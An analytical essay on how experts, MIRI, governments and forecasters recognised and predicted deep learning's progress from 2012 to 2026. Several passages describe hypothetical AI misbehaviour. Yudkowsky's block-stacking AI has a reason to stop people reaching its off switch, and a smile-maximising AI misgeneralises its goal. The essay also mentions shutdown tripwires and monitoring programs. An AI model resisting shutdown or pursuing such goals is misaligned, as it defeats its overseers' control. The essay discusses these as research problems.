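Neural networks support one half of Karnofsky's argument and count against the other. AlexNet fits his description of a tool, since it took in a photograph and displayed five guesses, and wasn't designed to persuade anyone to believe them. But Karnofsky also expected a tool to give "transparent views" into its reasoning. Google Maps can show every road it considered, whereas a list of AlexNet's weights doesn't help a reader understand its guesses. His other examples of current software were Google Search, Siri, Watson and the chess program Rybka. Both he and the institute were thinking mainly about programs that search through options, and neural networks, which were about to win the ImageNet contest, played little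 part in their dispute.

### "They lost, right?"

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is a transcript of a discussion in October 2013, a year after the ImageNet result. In it, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, who had renamed their organisation MIRI, spoke with Karnofsky, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, a scientist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

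At one point Yudkowsky recalled the old enthusiasm for neural networks that nobody understood. Steinhardt said they were still around. "They're still there but they lost, right?" Yudkowsky asked. Steinhardt was surprised and told him they were "the hottest thing around".

The exchange looks like a clear case of recognition lag, although Yudkowsky had noticed some of the progress. He immediately brought up deep belief networks, the kind that Hinton's group had pretrained in 2006. He didn't see them as a revival of the old method, because he thought they had a better theoretical basis and that one could look at the layers to see what categories they were forming. He said people were now happy to have methods with theoretical justifications and transparent internals.

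That was nearly the opposite of what had just happened in computer vision, where researchers had accepted AlexNet because of its score. Yet Steinhardt agreed with him. The recent change had evidently confused people inside the field too.

### Did the lag misdirect safety research?

Critics can point out that MIRI was proving theorems about ideal reasoners while others were training neural networks, but ignorance was probably not the reason. In the 2013 conversation, Muehlhauser said the fastest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He expected something like the systems other laboratories were building and still chose to work on a different design.

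Yudkowsky's reason was an analogy with autopilots. Engineers who write software for an aircraft choose a design from the start that lets them guarantee certain things about its behaviour, rather than building whatever works and making it safe afterwards. He thought the same applied to AI, and had little hope that handing another project a set of results thirty years later would make its system safe.

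Amodei tested this view with a prediction that within 10 or 20 years somebody, probably Google, would build a vision system about as good as the human visual cortex, using statistical methods like those of neural networks. He asked whether Yudkowsky would put such a system in a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was basically happy to, as long as it only helped the AI perceive things. He was much more nervous about learned behaviour that controlled how an AI changed itself, and about what the algorithms of the time might do on a computer the size of the moon.

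MIRI's best-known research problem at the time was the Löbian obstacle. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent and sufficiently powerful mathematical system can't prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that acts only on proof therefore has trouble approving a successor that reasons the same way, because it can't prove that the successor's conclusions will be correct.

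Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI considered this a real barrier to building AI. Yudkowsky told him it might never arise in practice. Yudkowsky valued the problem because it was precise enough for other people to work on, and he thought such problems were very hard to find. The choice therefore depended less on forecasts of which methods would succeed than on what a mathematician could start working on.

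Some of MIRI's general worries applied to neural networks anyway. Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile. It works ten thousand times in tests, then gains the power to produce smiling faces directly and covers the world with them. Steinhardt and Amodei thought only a very badly designed AI would behave like this. But the underlying point, that success in tests doesn't guarantee success in new circumstances, holds for any program that learns from examples.

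Yudkowsky also recalled suggesting an example for a chapter Bostrom was writing on the ethics of machines. In the example, a bank prevents its neural network from using race, but the network uses something correlated with race and rejects black applicants. He said he had thought this far-fetched, but that something very similar then happened.

Had Yudkowsky known more about neural networks, he should have expected MIRI's work to be less useful. A theory for a specially designed AI helps only if somebody builds that AI before a less careful laboratory succeeds with another method, and the faster neural networks improved, the less likely it was that the specially designed AI would come first. MIRI might still have worked on the same things, since Yudkowsky could have taken the opacity of neural networks as one more reason to build something else.

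### Did it delay cooperation with machine-learning researchers?

Karnofsky wanted AI safety to become an academic field on the scale of string theory. He thought the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team Yudkowsky had trained, and told MIRI to spend more time with people like Steinhardt who worked on AI. This puzzled Muehlhauser, because much of his job was trying to interest academics. They turned out to disagree about which academics to approach, as MIRI mostly sought mathematicians.

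In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Steinhardt mentioned programs that watch an expert drive and work out what the driver is trying to achieve, such as staying on smooth road and avoiding slippery patches. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky said he hadn't heard of it, although it bears directly on how an AI might learn human values, and he and colleagues had proposed such learning as a possible approach in 2010. When Steinhardt explained that people had classified the types of road in advance, Yudkowsky was less impressed, because he thought the hard part was getting a machine to form such concepts by itself.

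He was cautious about academics for several reasons that had little to do with neural networks. People who proposed safety schemes rarely tried to break them, as a computer-security expert would. He thought the Foresight Institute had failed in its attempt to engage academics on the risks of nanotechnology. He also estimated that only a tenth of the work on Friendly AI concerned the AI's goals. The rest was building the AI to an unusually high standard, and publishing that part might help a careless laboratory.

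Karnofsky replied that careless thinking was normal in a subject nobody took seriously and would disappear once good researchers took it up. Neither of them could test this, because hardly any machine-learning researchers were working on the problem.

AI researchers had also kept their distance. The 2009 panel recommended explaining to outsiders why they needn't worry, which was a poor way to begin working with them. One exception was Moshe Looks, a developer of human-level AI at Google. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, quoted Looks as urging other AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

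The two sides already had similar ideas about research. In 2009 the panel wanted better ways to verify the behaviour of complex systems. In 2011 Tallinn suggested "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. A few years later Selman proposed provable limits on behaviour and separate programs to monitor a running AI. The two sides could have worked on these ideas together in 2009 without agreeing about an intelligence explosion. The lag over neural networks may have slowed cooperation, but mutual distrust better explains most of the delay.

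### An argument that names no method

Defenders of MIRI can reply that it hardly matters who was right about neural networks, because the main argument doesn't depend on how an AI works or when it arrives. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that an AI with almost any goal will find energy and materials useful, and that people need both to survive. If the AI is much more capable than people and doesn't value their lives, they argued, it may take what people need, without any malice.

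One of the problems that Yudkowsky set Steinhardt in 2013 is also the same whether a programmer wrote the AI's goal or a neural network learned it. In this problem, an AI's goal is to stack red blocks as high as possible, and somebody reaches for its off switch. The stack will be lower if the AI is switched off, so it has a reason to block the switch. Yudkowsky wanted a design that pursued its goal but had no such reason, and he didn't know how to make one.

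The reply works against anyone who thinks that backing the wrong method refutes the argument. But the argument depends on the AI having a goal and acting on it, which Karnofsky questioned. Yudkowsky thought that even a "big soup of heuristics" could turn itself into something with definite goals, but Steinhardt and Amodei disagreed. Settling the matter would require knowing a good deal about the particular system.

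The method also affects how sudden an intelligence explosion would be. Yudkowsky and colleagues reported that most AI researchers thought software was the bottleneck. If so, chips would keep improving while researchers looked for the missing idea, and whoever found it could immediately run many fast copies of the AI on the surplus hardware. If Selman was right about deep learning, the idea came first and became practical only once hardware improved. An AI that appeared as soon as chips were barely good enough would have no surplus hardware to run on. This weakens the argument for a sudden explosion but doesn't refute it, because training a neural network takes far more computation than using it once, so the machines that trained it could then run many copies.

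The date when advanced AI will arrive matters most to people deciding what to do about it. Tallinn told Karnofsky in 2011 that safety tools were hard to value because of the "unknown gap" before anyone would need them. Karnofsky answered that this was exactly his issue. A donor couldn't decide from a general argument that advanced AI would be dangerous whether to pay for research now or wait until researchers knew what kind of machine they had to make safe.

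## 2010 to 2016: governments, jobs and weapons

Governments were less able than donors to wait and see what kind of AI researchers would build, because they already paid for research, set safety rules for cars and aircraft, and bought weapons. Yet the best-known American and British reports that discuss deep learning by name came out in October 2016, four years after the ImageNet result.

### What official reports made of machine learning

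Every four years, the US National Intelligence Council publishes a long-range forecast for policymakers. The December 2012 edition, *Global Trends 2030*, has a chapter on technology that covers big data, smart cities, robots, 3D printing and genetically modified crops. Its passages on computing and automation don't mention neural networks or machine learning. It briefly mentions artificial intelligence as something that might one day help organisations use all the data they collect.

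The analysts knew that internet companies had programs for recognising images and translating languages, but they classed these as big data. They also wrote that robots faced "major barriers", including in understanding their surroundings. Selman, co-chair of the Asilomar panel, later singled out understanding their surroundings as the problem on which progress had begun.

It would be unfair to call the analysts late, because they published only two months after the Florence workshop. They had held meetings on an earlier draft in nearly 20 countries, so much of the text must have been older than the ImageNet result. But they had consulted entrepreneurs and consultants in Silicon Valley, and Google had been working on deep networks for speech for some time. They had also just learned from an academic review of their four previous editions that they tended to underestimate how fast things change,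 as they had with the rise of China.

In a January 2014 speech about reforming electronic surveillance, President Obama ordered a 90-day study of big data. The resulting report, the Executive Office of the President's *Big Data* (2014), briefly describes "learning algorithms" as giving each variable a different weight and changing with the data they process. This description would fit a neural network or a much simpler statistical method equally well.

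The difference hardly mattered for the study, which was mainly about privacy and discrimination. It cites research in which searches for names associated with black people were more likely to bring up advertisements containing the word "arrest", though the research couldn't establish why. Someone who lost a job offer because of such an advertisement would have the same complaint whichever method was used to select it. In May 2016 a follow-up, also called *Big Data* (2016), included a section on the design of algorithmic systems and machine learning.

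The National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across the American government, was much more specific in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It explained how the layers of a deep network build on one another, and used the ImageNet challenge to show how fast the field was moving. By 2015 the best error rate was down to 3.5%, compared with about 5% for people. The council added that the success of very large networks had "come as a surprise to some experts".

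On the same day, 12 October 2016, the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence*. The committee credited deep learning, along with faster computers and more data, with ending "decades of somewhat slow progress". The report's introduction explains machine learning in general but not how a deep network works.

| Document | Published | Months after the Florence workshop | Treatment of machine learning |
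|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council | December 2012 | 2 | None in the passages on computing and automation |
| Executive Office of the President | May 2014 | 19 | A short passage on "learning algorithms" |
| Executive Office of the President | May 2016 | 43 | A section on algorithmic systems and machine learning |
| National Science and Technology Council | October 2016 | 48 | Explains deep learning and cites ImageNet |
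| House of Commons Science and Technology Committee | October 2016 | 48 | Names deep learning as a cause of progress |

The White House and the MPs had both started work some months earlier. The White House set up a subcommittee on machine learning in May 2016. The MPs' inquiry began on 22 March, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page, a week after AlphaGo finished its match against Lee Sedol. The MPs attributed the inquiry to the government's inability to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy when they asked for one, rather than to the match.

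Counting from these dates, the delay was 41 months in Britain and 43 in the United States. Both figures are upper limits on how long officials took to notice, because a less prominent document may have discussed deep learning sooner and officials can know about a technology without publishing anything. DARPA, the National Science Foundation and an intelligence research agency were all funding AI, so some of their staff must have been following the field. What the intelligence agencies knew may still be secret.

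### Jobs

Officials worried about automation well before they wrote about deep learning. In 2012 the National Intelligence Council thought robots might remove the need for human labour in some factories by 2030 and make inequality worse in rich countries, though it expected the change to be fairly slow. Industry already had more than 1.2 million robots, so people could expect this without having heard of ImageNet.

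The MPs cited two forecasts about manufacturing. In 2011 a study at Copenhagen Business School estimated that productivity in British manufacturing would rise by 22% if every industry used robots as heavily as the heaviest users did. The estimate assumes no technical progress, only that more factories buy existing kinds of robot.

Barclays Bank surveyed manufacturers in 2015 and predicted that investing £1.24 billion in automation could add £60.5 billion to the British economy over ten years. With a return of about £49 for each pound invested, it is hard to see why manufacturers hadn't already spent the money. Neither figure is much help in predicting how a new method of machine learning might affect employment.

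By 2016 machine-learning researchers had joined the discussion. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) for 28 June lists Michael Osborne, who worked on machine learning at Oxford, as a witness alongside a vice chairman of the consultancy Deloitte and a professor of education technology. The MPs concluded that there was no consensus on whether unemployment would rise or new jobs would replace the old ones.

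Job losses are hard to forecast partly because machines take over tasks, and most jobs consist of several. The National Science and Technology Council gives the example of a program that looked for cancer in images of lymph node cells. Its error rate was 7.5%, compared with 3.5% for a pathologist, but using both reduced the rate to 0.5%. Anyone who forecasts job losses by asking whether a machine can do a job's main task will miss cases like this, where the job changes but somebody still has to do it.

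The science council also reported an analysis by the president's economic advisers, who expected automation to do the most harm to people in lower-paid jobs. This looks less certain now, since machines could write school essays and simple programs before they could fold laundry. But employers won't necessarily replace workers with machines that can do their tasks, so the prediction could still be right.

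The Obama administration returned to the subject in a White House report published on 20 December 2016, a month before the president left office. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* called for "aggressive policy action" to help workers left worse off by automation.

### Driverless cars

Progress on driverless cars was hard for anyone in government to miss. DARPA had run races for driverless vehicles in the 2000s, and in 2012 intelligence analysts described cars that companies were testing on public roads, each with a person ready to take the wheel.

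The National Science and Technology Council explained why driving is hard to automate. The task has no concise description. A program can't simply obey every traffic law, because a good driver will cross a double yellow line to avoid a crash. Machine learning also works best in situations similar to those in its training examples, which may include few rare situations.

Rare accidents also make it hard to prove that a car is safe. American roads have about one death for every 100 million miles driven. If a driverless car is exactly that dangerous, the chance that a test fleet will cover *N* million miles without a death is

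P = e<sup>−N/100</sup>

After 100 million miles the chance of a clean record is still 37%, so such a record would prove little. The chance falls to 5% only after 300 million miles. A hundred cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would take 60 years to cover that distance.

Near misses are far more common than deaths, so reports of them would provide evidence much sooner. Airlines share such reports, but the science council found that the car industry had no comparable system. Even a minister who fully understood neural networks in 2012 would have lacked the information to decide when a driverless car was safe enough. In September 2016 the Transportation Department issued guidance with a 15-point safety assessment, and it planned to revise the guidance as more data came in.

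### Weapons

Debate about autonomous weapons doesn't depend on deep learning either. The National Science and Technology Council noted that the United States had built some autonomy into weapons for decades. A ship's gun that fires by itself at anything approaching above a certain speed would need only a radar and a simple rule, but a navy would still have to decide who may switch it on and who is responsible for its mistakes.

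Drones and military robots made questions about autonomous weapons more pressing. In 2012 the National Intelligence Council wrote that the American military had thousands of robots on battlefields and that unmanned aircraft were already launching missiles. It expected armies to use more of both to keep soldiers out of danger. It discussed these machines at some length in a chapter that leaves out machine learning, which suggests that robotics alone was enough to draw attention to autonomous weapons.

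Definitions from the time also fit older machines better than neural networks. The science council quotes one from the Defense Department, in which an automated system carries out only the specific actions that people have programmed and tested. A neural network that picks out targets would fit this definition poorly, because nobody programs its response to each image. The science council mentions that some trained networks will confidently identify an object in a picture that looks like random noise to people. This fault matters little in a photo album, but a weapon with it might pass every test and then fire at nothing, or at someone it should not have targeted.

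Deep learning gave governments a new reason to worry about weapons they were already discussing. By October 2016 the United States was taking part in international talks on lethal autonomous weapons, and its agencies were still working on a single government-wide policy. Public statements like these don't show how much the officials who began that work knew about neural networks.

Article 36, a campaign group concerned about such weapons, also gave written evidence for the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's hearing on 24 May 2016 (*Oral evidence*, 2016). One witness, Richard Moyes, complained that people sometimes present technology as if it were on "a relentless track" that nobody can change.

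### Would earlier knowledge have changed policy?

Governments are often slow to act on well-known technologies. Commercial drones had flown in the United States on a limited basis since the early 1990s, but the first rule allowing widespread commercial flights took effect only in August 2016. Demand grew mostly in the last few of those years, so the full gap overstates how slow the government was. Still, officials must have known about drones, and they took years to write the rule.

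The British government was also slow to act on a field it had publicly called important. In 2013 it named robotics and autonomous systems as one of eight "great technologies" in which the country would lead the world, and in March 2015 it promised a leadership council for the field. Nineteen months later, MPs found that the council still didn't exist.

The British government's failure to explain the evidence for its AI policy is a better sign of ignorance. But it could also mean that ministers had little or no policy, and they could have understood the technology well without one. In December 2016 the business department was asked how far the American recommendations applied to Britain. It pointed to the work that the Royal Society, the national academy of science, was doing on machine learning (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

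What officials did once they knew about the progress is the strongest reason to doubt that knowing earlier would have led to early regulation. The White House asked for public comments in June 2016 and received 161 responses, which generally opposed broad regulation of AI. Tania Mathias, who was then chairing the committee of MPs, likewise said in Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn* that it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations", though she wanted careful scrutiny to begin at once. People who thought such regulation was premature in 2016 are unlikely to have favoured it in 2012.

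The National Science and Technology Council went further, arguing that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near term whether or not fears of superintelligent machines were justified. It recommended that the government deal with existing problems of safety, security and privacy, and fund research on the more distant ones.

This argument is easier to accept if such machines are a long way off, and the science council was more confident of that than its evidence justified. In its covering letter, the council called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years (by 2036). Yet the report cites Müller and Bostrom's survey, whose combined medians were 2022 for a 10% chance and 2040 for a 50% chance. A straight line between those two points gives a chance of roughly 41% by 2036.

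The science council had grounds for discounting the survey. It called the predictions highly uncertain, and a machine that can do the work of most professions may fall short of human intelligence in other ways. But the council described the respondents simply as AI researchers, when many came from the AGI conferences.

Earlier knowledge could have made more difference to spending and recruitment. The science council wanted agencies to hire people with technical expertise, and it pointed out that the Labor Department had a research budget of $14 million, compared with more than $30 billion at the National Institutes of Health. The department was therefore poorly equipped to study how AI might help or harm workers. A larger budget in 2013 might have produced useful studies by 2016, but Congress would have had to approve the money, and a better score in a photo-labelling contest would have been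 a weak argument for it.

The intelligence council wrote in the next edition of its forecast, *Global Trends Paradox of Progress*, that automation and artificial intelligence "threaten to change industries faster". It also dropped the year from the title because it thought a year conveyed "a false precision".

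## Since 2017: the early 2010s as an argument about the present

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* against waiting for clearer signs of when human-level AI will arrive before preparing for it, because no sign would ever be clear enough. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the essay and quoted its warning that people who wait will not act "until it’s too late to help much, in the best case".

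The essay is one version of an argument from past surprise. Applied to the early 2010s, the argument runs:

1. Most experts failed to see the rise of deep learning coming.
2. Experts today are no better placed to see the next large advance coming.
3. Their calm about AI is therefore weak evidence that no such advance is near.

If experts forecast machine-learning progress no better than chance, their prediction of slow progress is not evidence that progress will be either slow or fast.

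The first premise is truer of how researchers forecast progress than of how quickly they recognized it. Few researchers foresaw the 2012 ImageNet result, but most computer vision researchers accepted it within about a year.

### Why Yudkowsky expected no alarm

Yudkowsky took his main examples from older technologies. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

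These predictions, like Coulom's remark about Go, are famous because they were wrong. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, noting that people also said "decades" when flight really was decades away. In his view, people often say "fifty years" only because they don't see how to do something, and an expert can feel just as stumped two years before it is done.

Yudkowsky added that the date of an invention depends on the people who know most, not on the average expert. Shortly before the first reactor ran, Fermi knew how to build it, while physicists outside the project probably still thought it was decades off. Experts also judge a problem by how hard it is with their present tools. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student in 2017 could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks in 2012.

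At a conference, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to interpret. Programs then scored 50 to 60%, and within months one reached about 70%. Neither prediction had failed when Yudkowsky wrote about the exchange, but he thought the silence showed that the panel's confidence about the distant future didn't come from any worked-out model of progress.

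The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that people look to each other to see whether it is acceptable to worry. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everybody hears it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

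If AI researchers behave like those students, they copy one another's calm, so a hundred calm experts provide less evidence than a hundred independent judgments would. This supports the third step of the argument even if experts have a good forecasting record. But the same reasoning would apply equally to a frightened group whose members were copying one another.

One reader of the essay replied with a 20-sided die. Somebody who rolls it until it shows a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. Experts who say "twenty years" right up to the invention may therefore have been reasoning well all along. But the chance of a 1 in the next two rolls is

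1 − (19/20)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 10%

so a person who expects to wait twenty years on these terms should still allow a one-in-ten chance that it happens within two. If the event is dangerous, that is enough to justify preparing. The mistake would be to treat an average wait of twenty years as a guarantee of safety.

### When experts expected too much

Anyone who took their examples from AI's early history would learn the opposite lesson. Muehlhauser (2016), who had left MIRI for Open Philanthropy, traced well-known predictions to their sources to see whether past hype was a reason to discount present forecasts.

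He dates the peak of the hype to between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he expected the machine that would start it in about 1994. In Michie's 1972 poll, 27% of the computer scientists expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and another 32% expected them within 20 to 50 years. All those dates had passed by 2022, so about three in five of the scientists expected such machines too soon.

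Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate this early optimism. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as promising that a machine would have average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it. The same article called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor as nearly ready to explore the moon. Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment.

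Some AI sceptics of the 1960s were right. The mathematician Claude Shannon wrote in 1963 that he expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve cells for a decade or two. Muehlhauser judges that Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on the AI of the day was largely correct, though AI researchers hardly answered it. Muehlhauser can't be sure it would have persuaded him at the time.

Experts have therefore erred in both directions, so their record of being surprised is a reason to forecast a wide range of dates rather than an early one. However, the failures of the 1960s also changed how experts talked. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few of them discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and that they had learned to guard against overclaiming. Only three of the forecasts in the collection he examined date from between 1971 and 1992. The calm of the AAAI panel in 2009 may owe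 something to this habit. If so, it partly reflected concern for reputation and is weak evidence of how fast AI was moving.

### What the winners learned

In AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that being proved right has made neural-network researchers overconfident. These researchers spent decades hearing that their method couldn't do one thing or another, and then it did. When somebody now tells them that no program can predict crime or job performance well, they tend to assume that this is another uninformed outsider who will be proved wrong.

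Narayanan and Kapoor think this confuses two kinds of obstacle. In the 1980s neural networks lacked data and computing power, and both arrived later. Predicting whether someone will commit a crime is hard for a different reason, because much of what will decide the outcome hasn't happened yet. For such tasks, they write, complicated methods have trouble beating simple statistical formulas. They mention in a footnote that some people consider the earlier neglect of neural networks a prudent response to the evidence of the time. If that is right, the researchers who persisted have less reason to think sceptics are usually wrong.

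This is a good reply to anyone who argues that deep learning will succeed at a task because it succeeded before against the odds. It is less useful against forecasts about mathematics or programming, where a computer can often check the answer and the obstacles look more like those of the 1980s. Even if bias makes the researchers overconfident, they may still be right about a particular task.

Leading laboratories concluded from AlexNet that bigger models and more data bring progress. Writing in Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee thinks the better lesson is not to get too attached to conventional wisdom, which now includes faith in scale. He saw "at least a chance" that the returns from scale would run out within a few years, in which case the field would need a new generation of stubborn nonconformists.

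Lee's advice is sound for research funders, since supporting a few unfashionable projects costs little. It is harder to use for forecasting. Hinton was stubborn and right, but many other stubborn researchers were wrong, and histories rarely mention them. It is also unclear which view now counts as conventional, because the heads of AI companies expect much faster progress than most forecasters do.

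### How recent forecasts turned out

Experts' recent forecasts are better evidence of whether they are well placed today. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including the progress of AI. Some were experts in the relevant subject and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

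| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results had been independent, the experts' figures would imply a chance of about one in 500 that all of them would happen. But all four depended on the same language models improving, so they weren't independent, and one mistake could explain all the errors in the table. The forecasters were also too optimistic about some technology, so their errors weren't simply due to timidity. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the experts' median forecast had been $3.50.

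Across all 38 questions whose answers were known, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that continued the existing trend. Their accuracy was also unrelated to their views on long-term risks. Somebody who underestimated the mathematics scores was about as likely to be worried about extinction as somebody who got them right, so we can't use these results to decide whose view of the risks to trust.

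The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel that includes highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

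A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Earlier models had each solved at most one problem, but together they had solved three, which makes the jump from one to five less impressive. Still, the experts had allowed five years for it.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly all predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though mathematicians may take years to confirm it.

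Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so the finding supports his view, but he included his own misses. He had forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026, and it was 94% by September. He blames his error on assuming that scores rise by a steady number of percentage points. On many benchmarks a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects two more will be far too low.

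Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. Experts' calm has therefore been a poor guide to what AI systems can do on tests, but a much better guide to how soon the economy would change.

### The moving date of AI 2027

The people who expected the fastest progress made mistakes too. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and become superintelligent during 2027. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* (2026) reported that the group had moved its dates later by the end of 2025. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

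In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. At that rate, a change that the scenario spread over a year would take about 18 months. By July they thought the figure was nearer 75%. Progress can lag behind an unusually fast scenario and still be well ahead of the median forecast, so these figures are consistent with the finding that experts' forecasts were too slow.

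In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reversed direction and moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was new data from METR, a research group that measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. The forecasters estimated that this length was doubling about every four months.

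On 5 November METR published a report on the pace of research inside Anthropic. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect that at some point in 2027 a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and 1.3 would support that forecast much less.

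The writer Zvi Mowshowitz saw recognition lag in the reaction, and complained in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people were correcting an earlier failure to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. He agreed with the direction of the change but worried that some people were now overreacting. He put the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

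In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam points out that a benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which favours tidy problems over ordinary work. Data from inside OpenAI and Google showed AI completing much shorter tasks on real projects than METR's chart suggests. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicted. If Naam is right, the experts who seemed too cautious about benchmarks may have been closer to the truth about AI's usefulness.

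### Experts and the public in 2026

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to its experts, to superforecasters and to members of the public, which nobody had done in the early 2010s.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance that AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task AI will complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
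| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Expect AI to make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |

The public expected slower progress than the experts did and was less happy about the prospect of AI. People can evidently dislike that prospect without expecting AI to advance quickly.

All three groups may be behind. When the survey opened, AI could complete tasks of up to 1.5 hours 80% of the time. Before it closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, more than the public had expected by the end of the year. If the length doubles every four months, it will grow from 1.5 hours to eight in about ten months, by early 2027. An expert who says 2030 must expect the trend to slow sharply. That could happen, but experts who assumed slower progress have mostly been wrong since 2022.

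The argument from past surprise also depends on experts being calm about AI, and many are not. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters judged it more likely than not that AI would cause a major harmful event by 2050. The AAAI panel, by contrast, advised reassuring the public. If the surprise of 2012 is a reason to discount experts' judgement, it is also a reason to discount their worry.

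### Public measurements and private models

An outsider such as Fortner had few public measurements of AI progress to consult in 2010. Today METR publishes measurements of task length, and the research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath and tracks AI companies' revenue. Anyone can look up these figures, which should shorten recognition lag in the areas they cover.

The same figures have done less to reduce forecast error. Todd knew in early 2025 that Epoch AI's data showed faster progress since 2024, but couldn't tell whether it would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The figures can also be hard to interpret. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that they don't know how long a task AI would have to be able to complete before a company could do without human programmers, or whether any finite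 length would be enough.

The other change since 2011 is that much of the best evidence is now private. Hinton's group presented its results openly and released code. AI companies now use new models internally before releasing them, and they have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence from their report because it might have helped competitors. METR also needs Anthropic's permission for access, which critics see as a threat to its independence.

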